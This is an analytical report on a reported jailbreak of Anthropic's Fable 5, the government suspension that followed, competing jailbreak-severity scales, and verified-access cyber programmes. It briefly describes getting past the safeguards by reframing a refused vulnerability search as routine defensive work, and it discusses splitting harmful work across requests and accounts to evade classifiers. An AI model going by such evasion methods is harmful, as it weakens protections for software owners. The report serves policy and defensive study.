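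The order required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

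CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. In *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a lawyer at the research group LawAI says the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers for a public service that people use over the internet.

### Whom Amazon told first

Herrera and Nolan report in Fortune that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and that Jassy then happened to raise the jailbreak on a call with officials about something else. If so, Amazon followed the order that coordinated disclosure requires. But Herrera and Nolan give no date for the notice to Anthropic, and their account of the call comes from unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Amazon's public statement says only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

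It is therefore not publicly known whether Anthropic heard before the government did. If the researchers began testing after the release, as Herrera and Nolan say, Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy spoke to officials. The company had seen a report by the evening of June 12, when it published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

It is also unclear who wanted the test. Fortune (2026) noted that a source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was answering a request and is harder to fault for telling officials quickly.

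Two days is much shorter than the 90 that Project Zero gives software vendors, though a company that runs a model on its own servers can respond faster than one whose customers have to install a patch. The choice of recipient was a larger departure from custom. CERT/CC can publish a flaw that a vendor neglects, but it cannot take the vendor's product off the market.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. It had also added about 50 organisations, including one that officials suspected of links to China, to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason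 for it, so the case is a poor guide to how officials would treat the same report about another company.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government publicly defended the order by citing the credibility of the report's source and the power of the model. According to CNAS, the administration called the source a "highly credible trusted partner". An official told Axios that other companies' models were not at the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. A person familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding. The order gave no technical details, and Anthropic said on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

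There were reasonable grounds for concern. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so any way around the safeguards deserved urgent attention. CNAS also notes that within hours the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in a single exchange, and within days had extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks. Anthropic disclosed this when it released the model. But in April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and nobody ordered that model offline.

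Anthropic argued that the reported jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company tested other models on the same tasks and reported that several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that all eight models it tested, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration exploit in the jailbreak report.

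Anthropic had a financial interest in its own assessment of the report, since its newest product was offline and it was preparing for a stock market listing. It showed the report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but agreed to ordinary defensive work on the same code. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris did not consider this a jailbreak, because she thought the model was doing what defenders need it to do.

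Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on June 16 (Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so other specialists could not check her reading of it.

Anthropic's comparison is also limited by its use of known and planted flaws. They are a convenient test because the researchers can tell whether the model found them, but weaker models are likely to find such flaws too. Officials presumably cared more about whether the technique would make Fable 5 reveal flaws that no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its account of the tests doesn't mention trying it on harder targets.

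The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, could have settled some of this. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but its verdict reached the public through Anthropic and does not address whether weaker models matched Fable 5. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the episode, states that CAISI verified Anthropic's figure for how often the new classifier blocks the technique. Anthropic does not claim this in its own post.

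### What the fix cost

The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, but Anthropic has not said how many additional harmless requests it flags. Without that number, the result is hard to judge, because a developer can block almost any technique by making a classifier strict enough.

If people send Fable 5 a million harmless coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly stops an extra 0.5% of them, that adds 5,000 interruptions a day. If 100 people a day try the reported technique, the classifier stops at least 99 of them. The interruptions could be justified if they kept those 99 people from obtaining something dangerous, but Anthropic's own tests suggest that they could have got the same results elsewhere. Fable 5 itself passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The best security argument for the new classifier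 is that the technique might also have worked on harder flaws.

Anthropic had already accepted many false alarms before the incident. Its classifiers sort requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which Anthropic aims to block entirely
- high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), which it also aims to block
- low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, much of which it blocks as a precaution
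- harmless work, such as debugging, which it aims to allow.

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the third group a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only into this margin obtains something that was probably harmless, and Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this category. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which affects security professionals most. The Resilient Cyber writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when the classifier intervened and moved him to Opus 4.8.

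Moussouris had argued that removing the reported behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software. The increase in false alarms supports her, although how strongly depends on its size. Anthropic says it will block high-risk work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Those controls would let it treat the same request differently depending on who sends it.

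A developer can also write more precise rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later rewrote its biology classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, listing harmless uses in detail. Anthropic then retrained the classifier to allow more of these uses while still blocking most harmful and dual-use requests. The company again did its own checking.

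### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The company attributed part of the trouble to the lack of a common measure, without which developers could not agree on which jailbreaks were urgent and governments had no agreed threshold for acting. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes.

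- *Capability gain* is uplift, measured against existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the jailbreak works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
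- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort someone who already knows the jailbreak needs to produce a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn of the jailbreak.

The scorer adds the four ratings and converts the total into a level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the level is 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of level 4, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour for many kinds of attack, and an example of level 0, an exercise like those in common programming tutorials.

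A scorer can raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, if no defence is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness.

The scale needs this discretion because very different jailbreaks can get the same total score. A jailbreak that gives experts a devastating new ability, but is narrow, hard to use and secret, could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, while one that is slightly worrying in every respect would score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Both total 4, but the first might be urgent enough to justify waking people at night.

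### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic's main worked example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software, in December 2021, before any other tool can. Capability gain would score at or near the top, since even experts did not know of the flaw and the software was running almost everywhere. Breadth is 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, and discoverability may also be 0 if the finder tells only the developer. The total could then be modest, but Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level.

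If the same jailbreak produces the same answer today, its capability gain is 0 and it drops to level 0, even though the model's behavior has not changed.

This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but a rating can go out of date within months as open-weight models catch up. The comparison with other AI models also shares a weakness with OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2. If several companies each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each jailbreak may seem to add little, even though attackers have gained a great deal in total.

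The Amazon report's severity rating depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, the gain was 0, so the jailbreak belongs at level 0. Anthropic wrote this rule after the episode, and the rule would have cleared the company. An official who thought the gain was real but small might give it a 1, and then the other axes would count. The technique worked on several flaws and was easy to think of, which Anthropic treats as nearly equivalent to being public. The need for manual steps would lower the total slightly. A one-point disagreement could therefore separate a finding that calls for no action from a fairly serious one.

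### Two other ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS had published its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. They are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

| What is rated | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Help to the attacker | Capability gain | Unlocks: how dangerous the material is, and whether people could already get it |
| Range of requests | Breadth, within cyber security | Universality: one prompt, many in a field, or several fields |
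| Length of the interaction | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or a long autonomous task |
| Effort to mount an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Spread of the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one expert team to a published prompt |
| Overall result | A level from 0 to 4, which a scorer can raise | A judgement, with no formula |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that lasts for one answer may give an attacker a paragraph, whereas one that survives a long task could let the model carry out much of an attack. Anthropic's draft can account for this only indirectly. But CNAS gives no scores or thresholds, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about what to do.

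The proposals also differ on who decides. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run an industry-wide testing process that would rate each jailbreak and authorise disclosure. The response would depend on the rating, ranging from repairing the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

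0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla started, already used a formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors on which the jailbreak works, BM is the share of tested models, and RT is the share of tested subjects. FD represents how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on half of the subjects and gets the most dangerous output scores about 5.2 if it affects one vendor in five and three models in 30, and 8.5 if it affects all the vendors and models.

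Under 0DIN's formula, a jailbreak becomes more serious as it works on more companies' models. On Anthropic's scale it might become less serious, because an attacker who can get the same help from a rival's model gains less from Claude. Anthropic's scale suits a company deciding whether to withdraw one model, since the company needs to know what that would prevent. A body that coordinates repairs across the industry needs to know how many companies to warn, so 0DIN's formula suits it better.

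### Who scores, and how fast

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to guide its own responses, and it reviews the jailbreaks that researchers submit through its HackerOne programme. The draft does not provide for an independent scorer, a deadline for the rating or an appeal, so two parties who disagree about an axis would share a vocabulary but have no way to settle the dispute. The draft would not have bound the Commerce Department in June.

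The rule that nobody may lower a rating offers limited protection against a lenient developer. It stops the company from explaining away a high total, but not from giving low scores on the axes.

Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has promised to start deploying initial defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. That confirmation could take the longest. In June the company had 90 minutes to comply, while the joint review of the evidence took about two weeks. A severity scale can't close that gap unless somebody has the staff and access to run comparisons within hours.

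The Resilient Cyber article objects to companies owning the scale others use to judge their models, and would move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the article's author discloses that he is one of its founding members. He also wants ratings to reflect where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a system that can change a company's live servers than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer often can't know where its model is running, so its customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. He doubts that most would, since most didn't with CVSS.

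In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

### Would the scale work for biology?

Anthropic designed the scale for cyber security, and its first axis, capability gain, would be the hardest to transfer to biology. In June, the company could estimate capability gain by running eight other models on the same code and comparing the results. In biology, Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week laboratory trial and got an inconclusive result, and nobody could run such a trial for each new jailbreak. A scorer would have to rely on expert opinion or written tests, which are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do.

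Ease of weaponization would also need a new definition. In the draft it mainly measures skill at using language models, but much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon comes after the model has answered, when someone has to obtain materials and make an experiment work.

A jailbreak that repeated biological instructions already public would score 0 for capability gain, which a reader might take to mean the material was safe. A biological version of the scale would also have to specify whether Anthropic's provision for raising a level when no quick defence exists applies to the jailbreak, which a classifier may be able to block, or to the instructions, which a classifier cannot retract.

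0DIN has partly covered both fields. Its *JEF Framework Expansion* reports that the scoring software began with four subjects, including nerve agents, and now covers seven, including anthrax. One formula can therefore compare jailbreaks across fields, but it rates the model's output and does not measure uplift over what an attacker could find elsewhere.

### The executive order and Gold Eagle

A week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The NSA would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. The order states that this part of it does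 not authorise compulsory licensing.

None of this was ready on June 9, so Anthropic had no finished process to follow. The Commerce Department then used a different legal power to require approval for foreign users. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

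The same order gave the Treasury, working with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check reports and help distribute fixes. AI models can now find flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them, and several teams may report the same flaw. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days late, and said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities.

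Companies take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the initiative could not order anyone to repair a flaw, and that the government had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Attackers could use a stolen list of unrepaired flaws to break into banks and utilities. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the main legal protections for companies that share this information were authorised only until September 30, 2026.

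ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a more modest tool than the White House had announced. The tool receives vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, CERT/CC's existing system. The experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to patch first.

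Gold Eagle handles the flaws that AI models find in other people's software, and the order gives it no role in rating jailbreaks of those models. The vulnerabilities in the Amazon report could have been reported to Gold Eagle if they had been new, but the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards would still have been between Anthropic and whichever officials heard about it.

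## 2026: verified access, stated purpose, request logs and rate limits

In the months after the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic expanded a programme that relaxes its safeguards for vetted security professionals. OpenAI runs a similar one. Approved users get a model that refuses fewer cyber security requests. In return, they prove their identity, state their purpose and usually let the company keep a record of their requests.

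### From Glasswing to three tiers

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added tiers for people who did more to prove they were defenders. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak.

Anthropic first gave access to a smaller group. In April, through Project Glasswing, it gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 large organisations, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. A separate Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.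 According to the Singapore news channel CNA, Anthropic merged the two programs on October 6 and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest of three new tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools |
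| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, each reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same defensive work as Defense Access |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing, with access to specialised cyber models |

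People who only want to review their own code or patch known flaws need neither programme, because the ordinary models will help them.

Some requests stay off limits even to approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier. Safeguards still block Red Team Access users from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. OpenAI reduces refusals for Daybreak Blue users on models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but keeps its standard safeguards on the more capable Astra for users without Daybreak Red.

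Neither programme helps biologists. Anthropic's biology safeguards apply in all three tiers, so a virologist whose questions trigger them would have to seek an exemption some other way. The biological bounties let accepted applicants attack a model to test its safeguards, but they don't support ordinary research. The biological data schemes control access to datasets and specialised tools, not chatbots.

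The cyber model's use of consent would also be hard to copy in biology. A tester can show that a bank agreed to an attack on its own servers, but an accident with a dangerous pathogen would endanger people who never agreed to the work. A biological programme would need something else, such as approval from the kind of institutional committee that already reviews dual-use experiments in the United States.

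### Identity, purpose and permission

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name and give investigators somebody to look for if an attack happens.

Both companies also try to stop criminals from taking over approved accounts, which are worth stealing because they have fewer safeguards. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the digital keys that connect their software to its models at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in the Defense tier.

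An identity check can't show what someone intends to do, since a criminal may have a valid passport and no record. It also excludes people who work under a pseudonym, as some bug hunters do. Because of the account security, OpenAI warns, people who lose both their sign-in methods and their recovery keys may never get their accounts back.

Applicants must also say what they will use the model for. They can invent a plausible purpose, so this requirement stops few people by itself. It is more useful later, when the company can compare the stated purpose with what the account does. If a hospital's security team says it analyses malware and then starts asking about a bank's payment system, a reviewer has reason to ask why. But researchers often don't know in advance where their work will lead, and they may not want to describe an unpublished idea to the company whose model they are studying.

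A stated purpose also limits who benefits from the access. Anthropic's basic approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A consultant using the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. Under a managed service, clients may receive only finished work that the consultant's staff have reviewed. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak users extend their access to customers, and directs companies that want this to a separate partner programme. Without such rules, one approved company could resell access to people who would have failed the screening.

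Proof of permission is especially important for penetration testing, because a test and an attack can involve exactly the same steps. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI limits users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. These rules should prevent some honest mistakes, such as a tester straying onto a supplier's server, and give the companies clear grounds for removing users who break them.

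These controls are much weaker against a determined attacker. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) makes a similar point about hacking tools that ask a person to approve each action. Approval helps well-meaning operators avoid accidents, but an attacker can approve an attack on someone who never consented. In its published requirements, Anthropic asks for confirmation that permission exists, not for a copy of the permission for each test, and the model often has no means of identifying the owner of the system it is attacking.

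Anthropic therefore also asks Red Team applicants for evidence that is harder to fake. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw with a CVE ID. An in-house team needs proof of its organisation's security programme, such as a current certificate from an auditor, plus evidence of its members' skill or past work. Anthropic prefers links to public registries that it can check itself. These requirements make it harder to impersonate a testing firm, but they also make it difficult to start a new one.

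OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, acknowledges that these screening checks will not prevent all misuse and says they work alongside the company's other safeguards.

### A screening example

Suppose 10,000 people apply to an access programme, 10 of them are malicious, and the company catches 80% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 15% of the honest ones. All of these figures are invented. The company would approve two malicious applicants and refuse about 1,500 honest ones. About one in 4,250 of the people it approved would be malicious, compared with one in 1,000 of those who applied.

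Almost everyone the company refuses is honest, because so few applicants are attackers. If stricter checks caught 90% of the malicious applicants but doubled the rate of wrongful refusals to 30%, they would keep out one more attacker and another 1,500 defenders. That might be reasonable for a tier that lets people practise attacks on power grids, but it would be hard to justify for one that mainly lets them analyse malware.

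Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again after seven days, which also changes the result. If everyone refused in the example tried twice more, and each decision were independent, only about 34 honest applicants would still lack access, but about five of the 10 malicious ones would have it. Real decisions aren't independent, since a forged certificate that fails once will probably fail again. An honest applicant can often return with better evidence, which is why Anthropic recommends reapplying. Allowing it seems worthwhile if reviewers can see the reasons for earlier refusals.

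Outsiders can't replace these invented numbers with real ones. Neither company's programme page gives the number of applicants or the share refused, and no company could easily learn how many malicious people it has approved.

### Who is left out

Individuals cannot join Anthropic's Red Team or Specialized tiers. An independent researcher with a long record of finding serious flaws can get only Defense Access, while a less experienced employee of an approved testing firm can write exploits. OpenAI has the same rule for Daybreak Red, though it says it has made exceptions for some individuals.

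The rule has some justification, because an organisation has a registration, insurers, clients and managers who can notice that an employee is behaving oddly. It can also meet security requirements that would burden one person, including background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. But the rule uses employment as a proxy for trustworthiness. People who find flaws in their spare time have contributed a great deal to computer security, and some now have worse tools than the companies whose products they examine.

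New firms also have trouble qualifying. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, a recent CVE credit or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent client work. A founder who leaves a large firm to work alone could not meet the Red Team requirements in her first week unless the new firm already had a credit or accreditation in its own name.

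This scheme does not suit researchers who study AI misuse well. Anthropic lists the evidence expected from in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. Universities may apply to the programme, but the list does not cover a university group that wants to measure how much a model with fewer safeguards would help an attacker. Such a group tests the model, not a client's network, so asking for a system owner's permission would make little sense if the group worked only on practice machines.

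According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), one reason Anthropic may refuse an organisation is that a government could compel it to hand over its access. This could exclude a hospital's security team because of the country it works in, even if nobody doubts the team itself. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

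Even qualified applicants lack access while they wait for a decision. In early December, Anthropic aimed to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but said high demand was delaying Red Team decisions. It had no target for Specialized applications. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it, which helps a malware analyst more than a penetration tester whose contract is about to start.

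### Limits on seats and requests

Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. Limiting users means there are fewer accounts to steal and fewer employees who might sell what they learn. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its cap, all of its workspaces lose access to the programme until it removes the extra people. The caps may force a large testing firm to give most of its staff a weaker tool.

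Anthropic also has a rate limit that lets subscribers on certain plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on the Mythos and Fable models, but it seems intended to ration computing power. A limit aimed at misuse would count only the requests that a safeguard classifier flagged as suspicious. Neither company's programme page mentions such a limit, though a company might reasonably keep the threshold secret.

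A cap could help by limiting the number of attempts an attacker can make from one account. The attacker in the earlier example has a 1% chance of success per attempt, and so about a 63% chance over 100 attempts. If the company suspends any account after 20 flagged requests, he has about an 18% chance with one account and needs five accounts to make all 100 attempts. The table gives the number of accounts needed for a 63% chance under different invented assumptions.

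| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | Accounts with a cap of 20 | Accounts with a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |

A better classifier and a lower cap multiply each other's effect, and screening adds to it. If an attacker passes identity checks one time in five, getting 50 accounts would take about 250 applications, and somebody would probably notice that many from one source. If accounts were free and needed only an email address, getting 50 would be a minor inconvenience.

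The cap also hinders honest users, especially the ones these programmes are meant to serve. A penetration tester whose ordinary work triggers three flags a day would reach the cap of 20 in a week. The company could raise the cap for approved testers or stop counting requests that their tier allows, which is another reason to verify who they are.

A rate limit also does not stop a jailbreak that works the first time. It protects best against trial and error, and only if the company can tell that several accounts belong to the same person, which requires comparing the accounts' requests.

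### What request logs catch

An attacker can split harmful work into pieces that look harmless separately and spread them over several days or accounts. A classifier that sees one request at a time may miss the connection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the 30-day data retention rule the company introduced with Fable 5. Under this rule, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless it needs them for a safety investigation or is legally required to keep them.

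Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise. A longer period would help investigators solve more cases, but it would also leave more confidential material in one place. If victims discover an intrusion six weeks after the attacker planned it, Anthropic may already have deleted the most useful records, unless something had prompted it to investigate earlier.

By default, the Cyber Verification Program requires that Anthropic's staff be able to review what its automated systems flag. An approved tester's legitimate work looks much like an attack, so a person has to decide whether a flagged request fits the account's tier and stated purpose. The automated systems' false alarms show that they can't make this decision reliably.

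Anthropic says it limits what those reviewers can do. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, the company lets only a small group of approved people see flagged data, prevents them from exporting it, and logs each time they view it in a record that can't be altered. JetStream Security points out that this still isn't the same as storing nothing, a difference that matters to organizations with legal duties of confidentiality, such as hospitals and law firms.

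### What request logs expose

Request logs are riskier for security researchers than for most users. A penetration tester's requests may describe a client's network and the unfixed flaws she has found in it. She may also have promised the client not to share this information with another company. The combined logs of many testers would be extremely valuable to a thief.

People who evaluate AI systems face an additional problem, because the company that keeps their prompts also makes the product they are testing. Private test questions stop being private once the developer has a copy. MLCommons gave this as one of its reasons for leaving closed models out of its jailbreak benchmark. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise customers' data without explicit permission and never will, but an independent researcher with a personal subscription isn't an enterprise customer. Even if the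 developer didn't train on her prompts, it could see which weaknesses she was looking for and prepare its reply before she published.

Large customers had enough bargaining power to change the retention rule. Many regulated businesses had previously used models under zero data retention, where the developer analyses prompts and answers without storing them. Anthropic's customers told the company that the 30-day rule made its new models difficult to use. On August 19, OpenAI announced that it was testing an alternative, Private Safety Processing (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The system looks for signs of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning.

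Anthropic had dropped its data retention rule by early September, less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that automated warnings go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer has to employ people to handle them.

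This should work well against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, since the customer wants to catch both. It would fail if the customer itself were the attacker, because the attacker would receive the warnings, so Anthropic would depend more on having screened the organisation properly. OpenAI's design avoids this problem by sending the warning to OpenAI, but the company then has to decide what to do with less evidence. Both systems protect customers from inspection by the developer's staff, but software still has to read the prompts to find misuse.

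In early December, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not yet generally available. Until it was, organisations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models could use the Cyber Verification Program without data retention for internal work. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. Customers who have zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models.

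These exceptions are for organisations. An independent researcher with a secret test set or a nervous source has as strong a claim to confidentiality as a bank, but the bank is a more valuable customer. A university or other outside body could partly remedy this by holding academic users' logs and reviewing the warnings, much as IBBIS holds hazardous data for Microsoft's team. The outside body would have less at stake than the developer in what the researchers were about to publish.

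### Withdrawing access

A company that finds misuse in its logs can close the account immediately. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Withdrawing access can limit an ongoing attack, but it can't take back an exploit the model has already written.

Withdrawing a user's access by mistake could stop a client's penetration test halfway through. On its page, Anthropic says that rejected applicants can apply again, but describes no appeal for approved users who lose their access. Longpre and colleagues objected to similar discretion in safe harbor policies. The problem is worse here because the user has given the company her identity, her purpose and a record of her work. If she has publicly criticised the company's safeguards, she can't easily rule out that the criticism led to her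 losing access.

### Anthropic's test of the tiers

Anthropic tested whether its safeguards behave differently in each tier. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 10 challenges in CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times, for a total of 50 trials per setting.

| Setting | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
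|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model completed 68% of the challenges under Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that it completed 67.6% with no safeguards. The Red Team safeguards therefore made no measurable difference to its performance on these challenges.

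That is the intended result for genuine penetration testers, who need the model to carry out attacks. But if an impostor gets into the Red Team tier, the safeguards will not slow him down on this kind of work. Nearly all of the protection then comes from screening users before they get access and reviewing their logs afterwards.

The Defense result is more reassuring but less certain. Four of 50 attempts succeeded, or 8%, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because repeated attempts at the same challenge tend to have similar results. All four successes could have come from one challenge that the classifier failed to recognise. An impostor with Defense Access who can choose the target, or divide the job into smaller requests, might succeed more than 8% of the time.

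The published results also don't show how well Defense Access works for defenders. CyScenarioBench consists of attacks, so the tier was mostly right to block 46 trials. To show that, Anthropic would have to run permitted tasks, such as analysing real malware, and report how many the safeguards interrupted. Anthropic tells users to expect some wrongful blocks in every tier, but gives no rate. The test also provides little evidence on whether the Red Team tier's remaining restrictions work, since they blocked nothing.

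According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could safely share advanced cyber abilities with more defenders. The results support only part of that claim, because the test began after people had been assigned to a tier and couldn't show whether Anthropic assigns the right people to each one. The test included no forged certificates, front companies or honest employees who later turned to crime. Anthropic could test its screening much as it tests its models, by hiring people to submit false applications and publishing the share that succeed. It could also ask an independent panel to reassess a sample of refusals. Until somebody runs these checks, the 80% and 15% in the screening example could be generous or much too harsh.

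### How long does a restriction matter?

An attacker who fails the screening can wait for a comparable model that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that this wait is four to seven months for cyber tasks. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, a comparable model could have become available between August and November. For Mythos 5, released in June, the range would be October to January.

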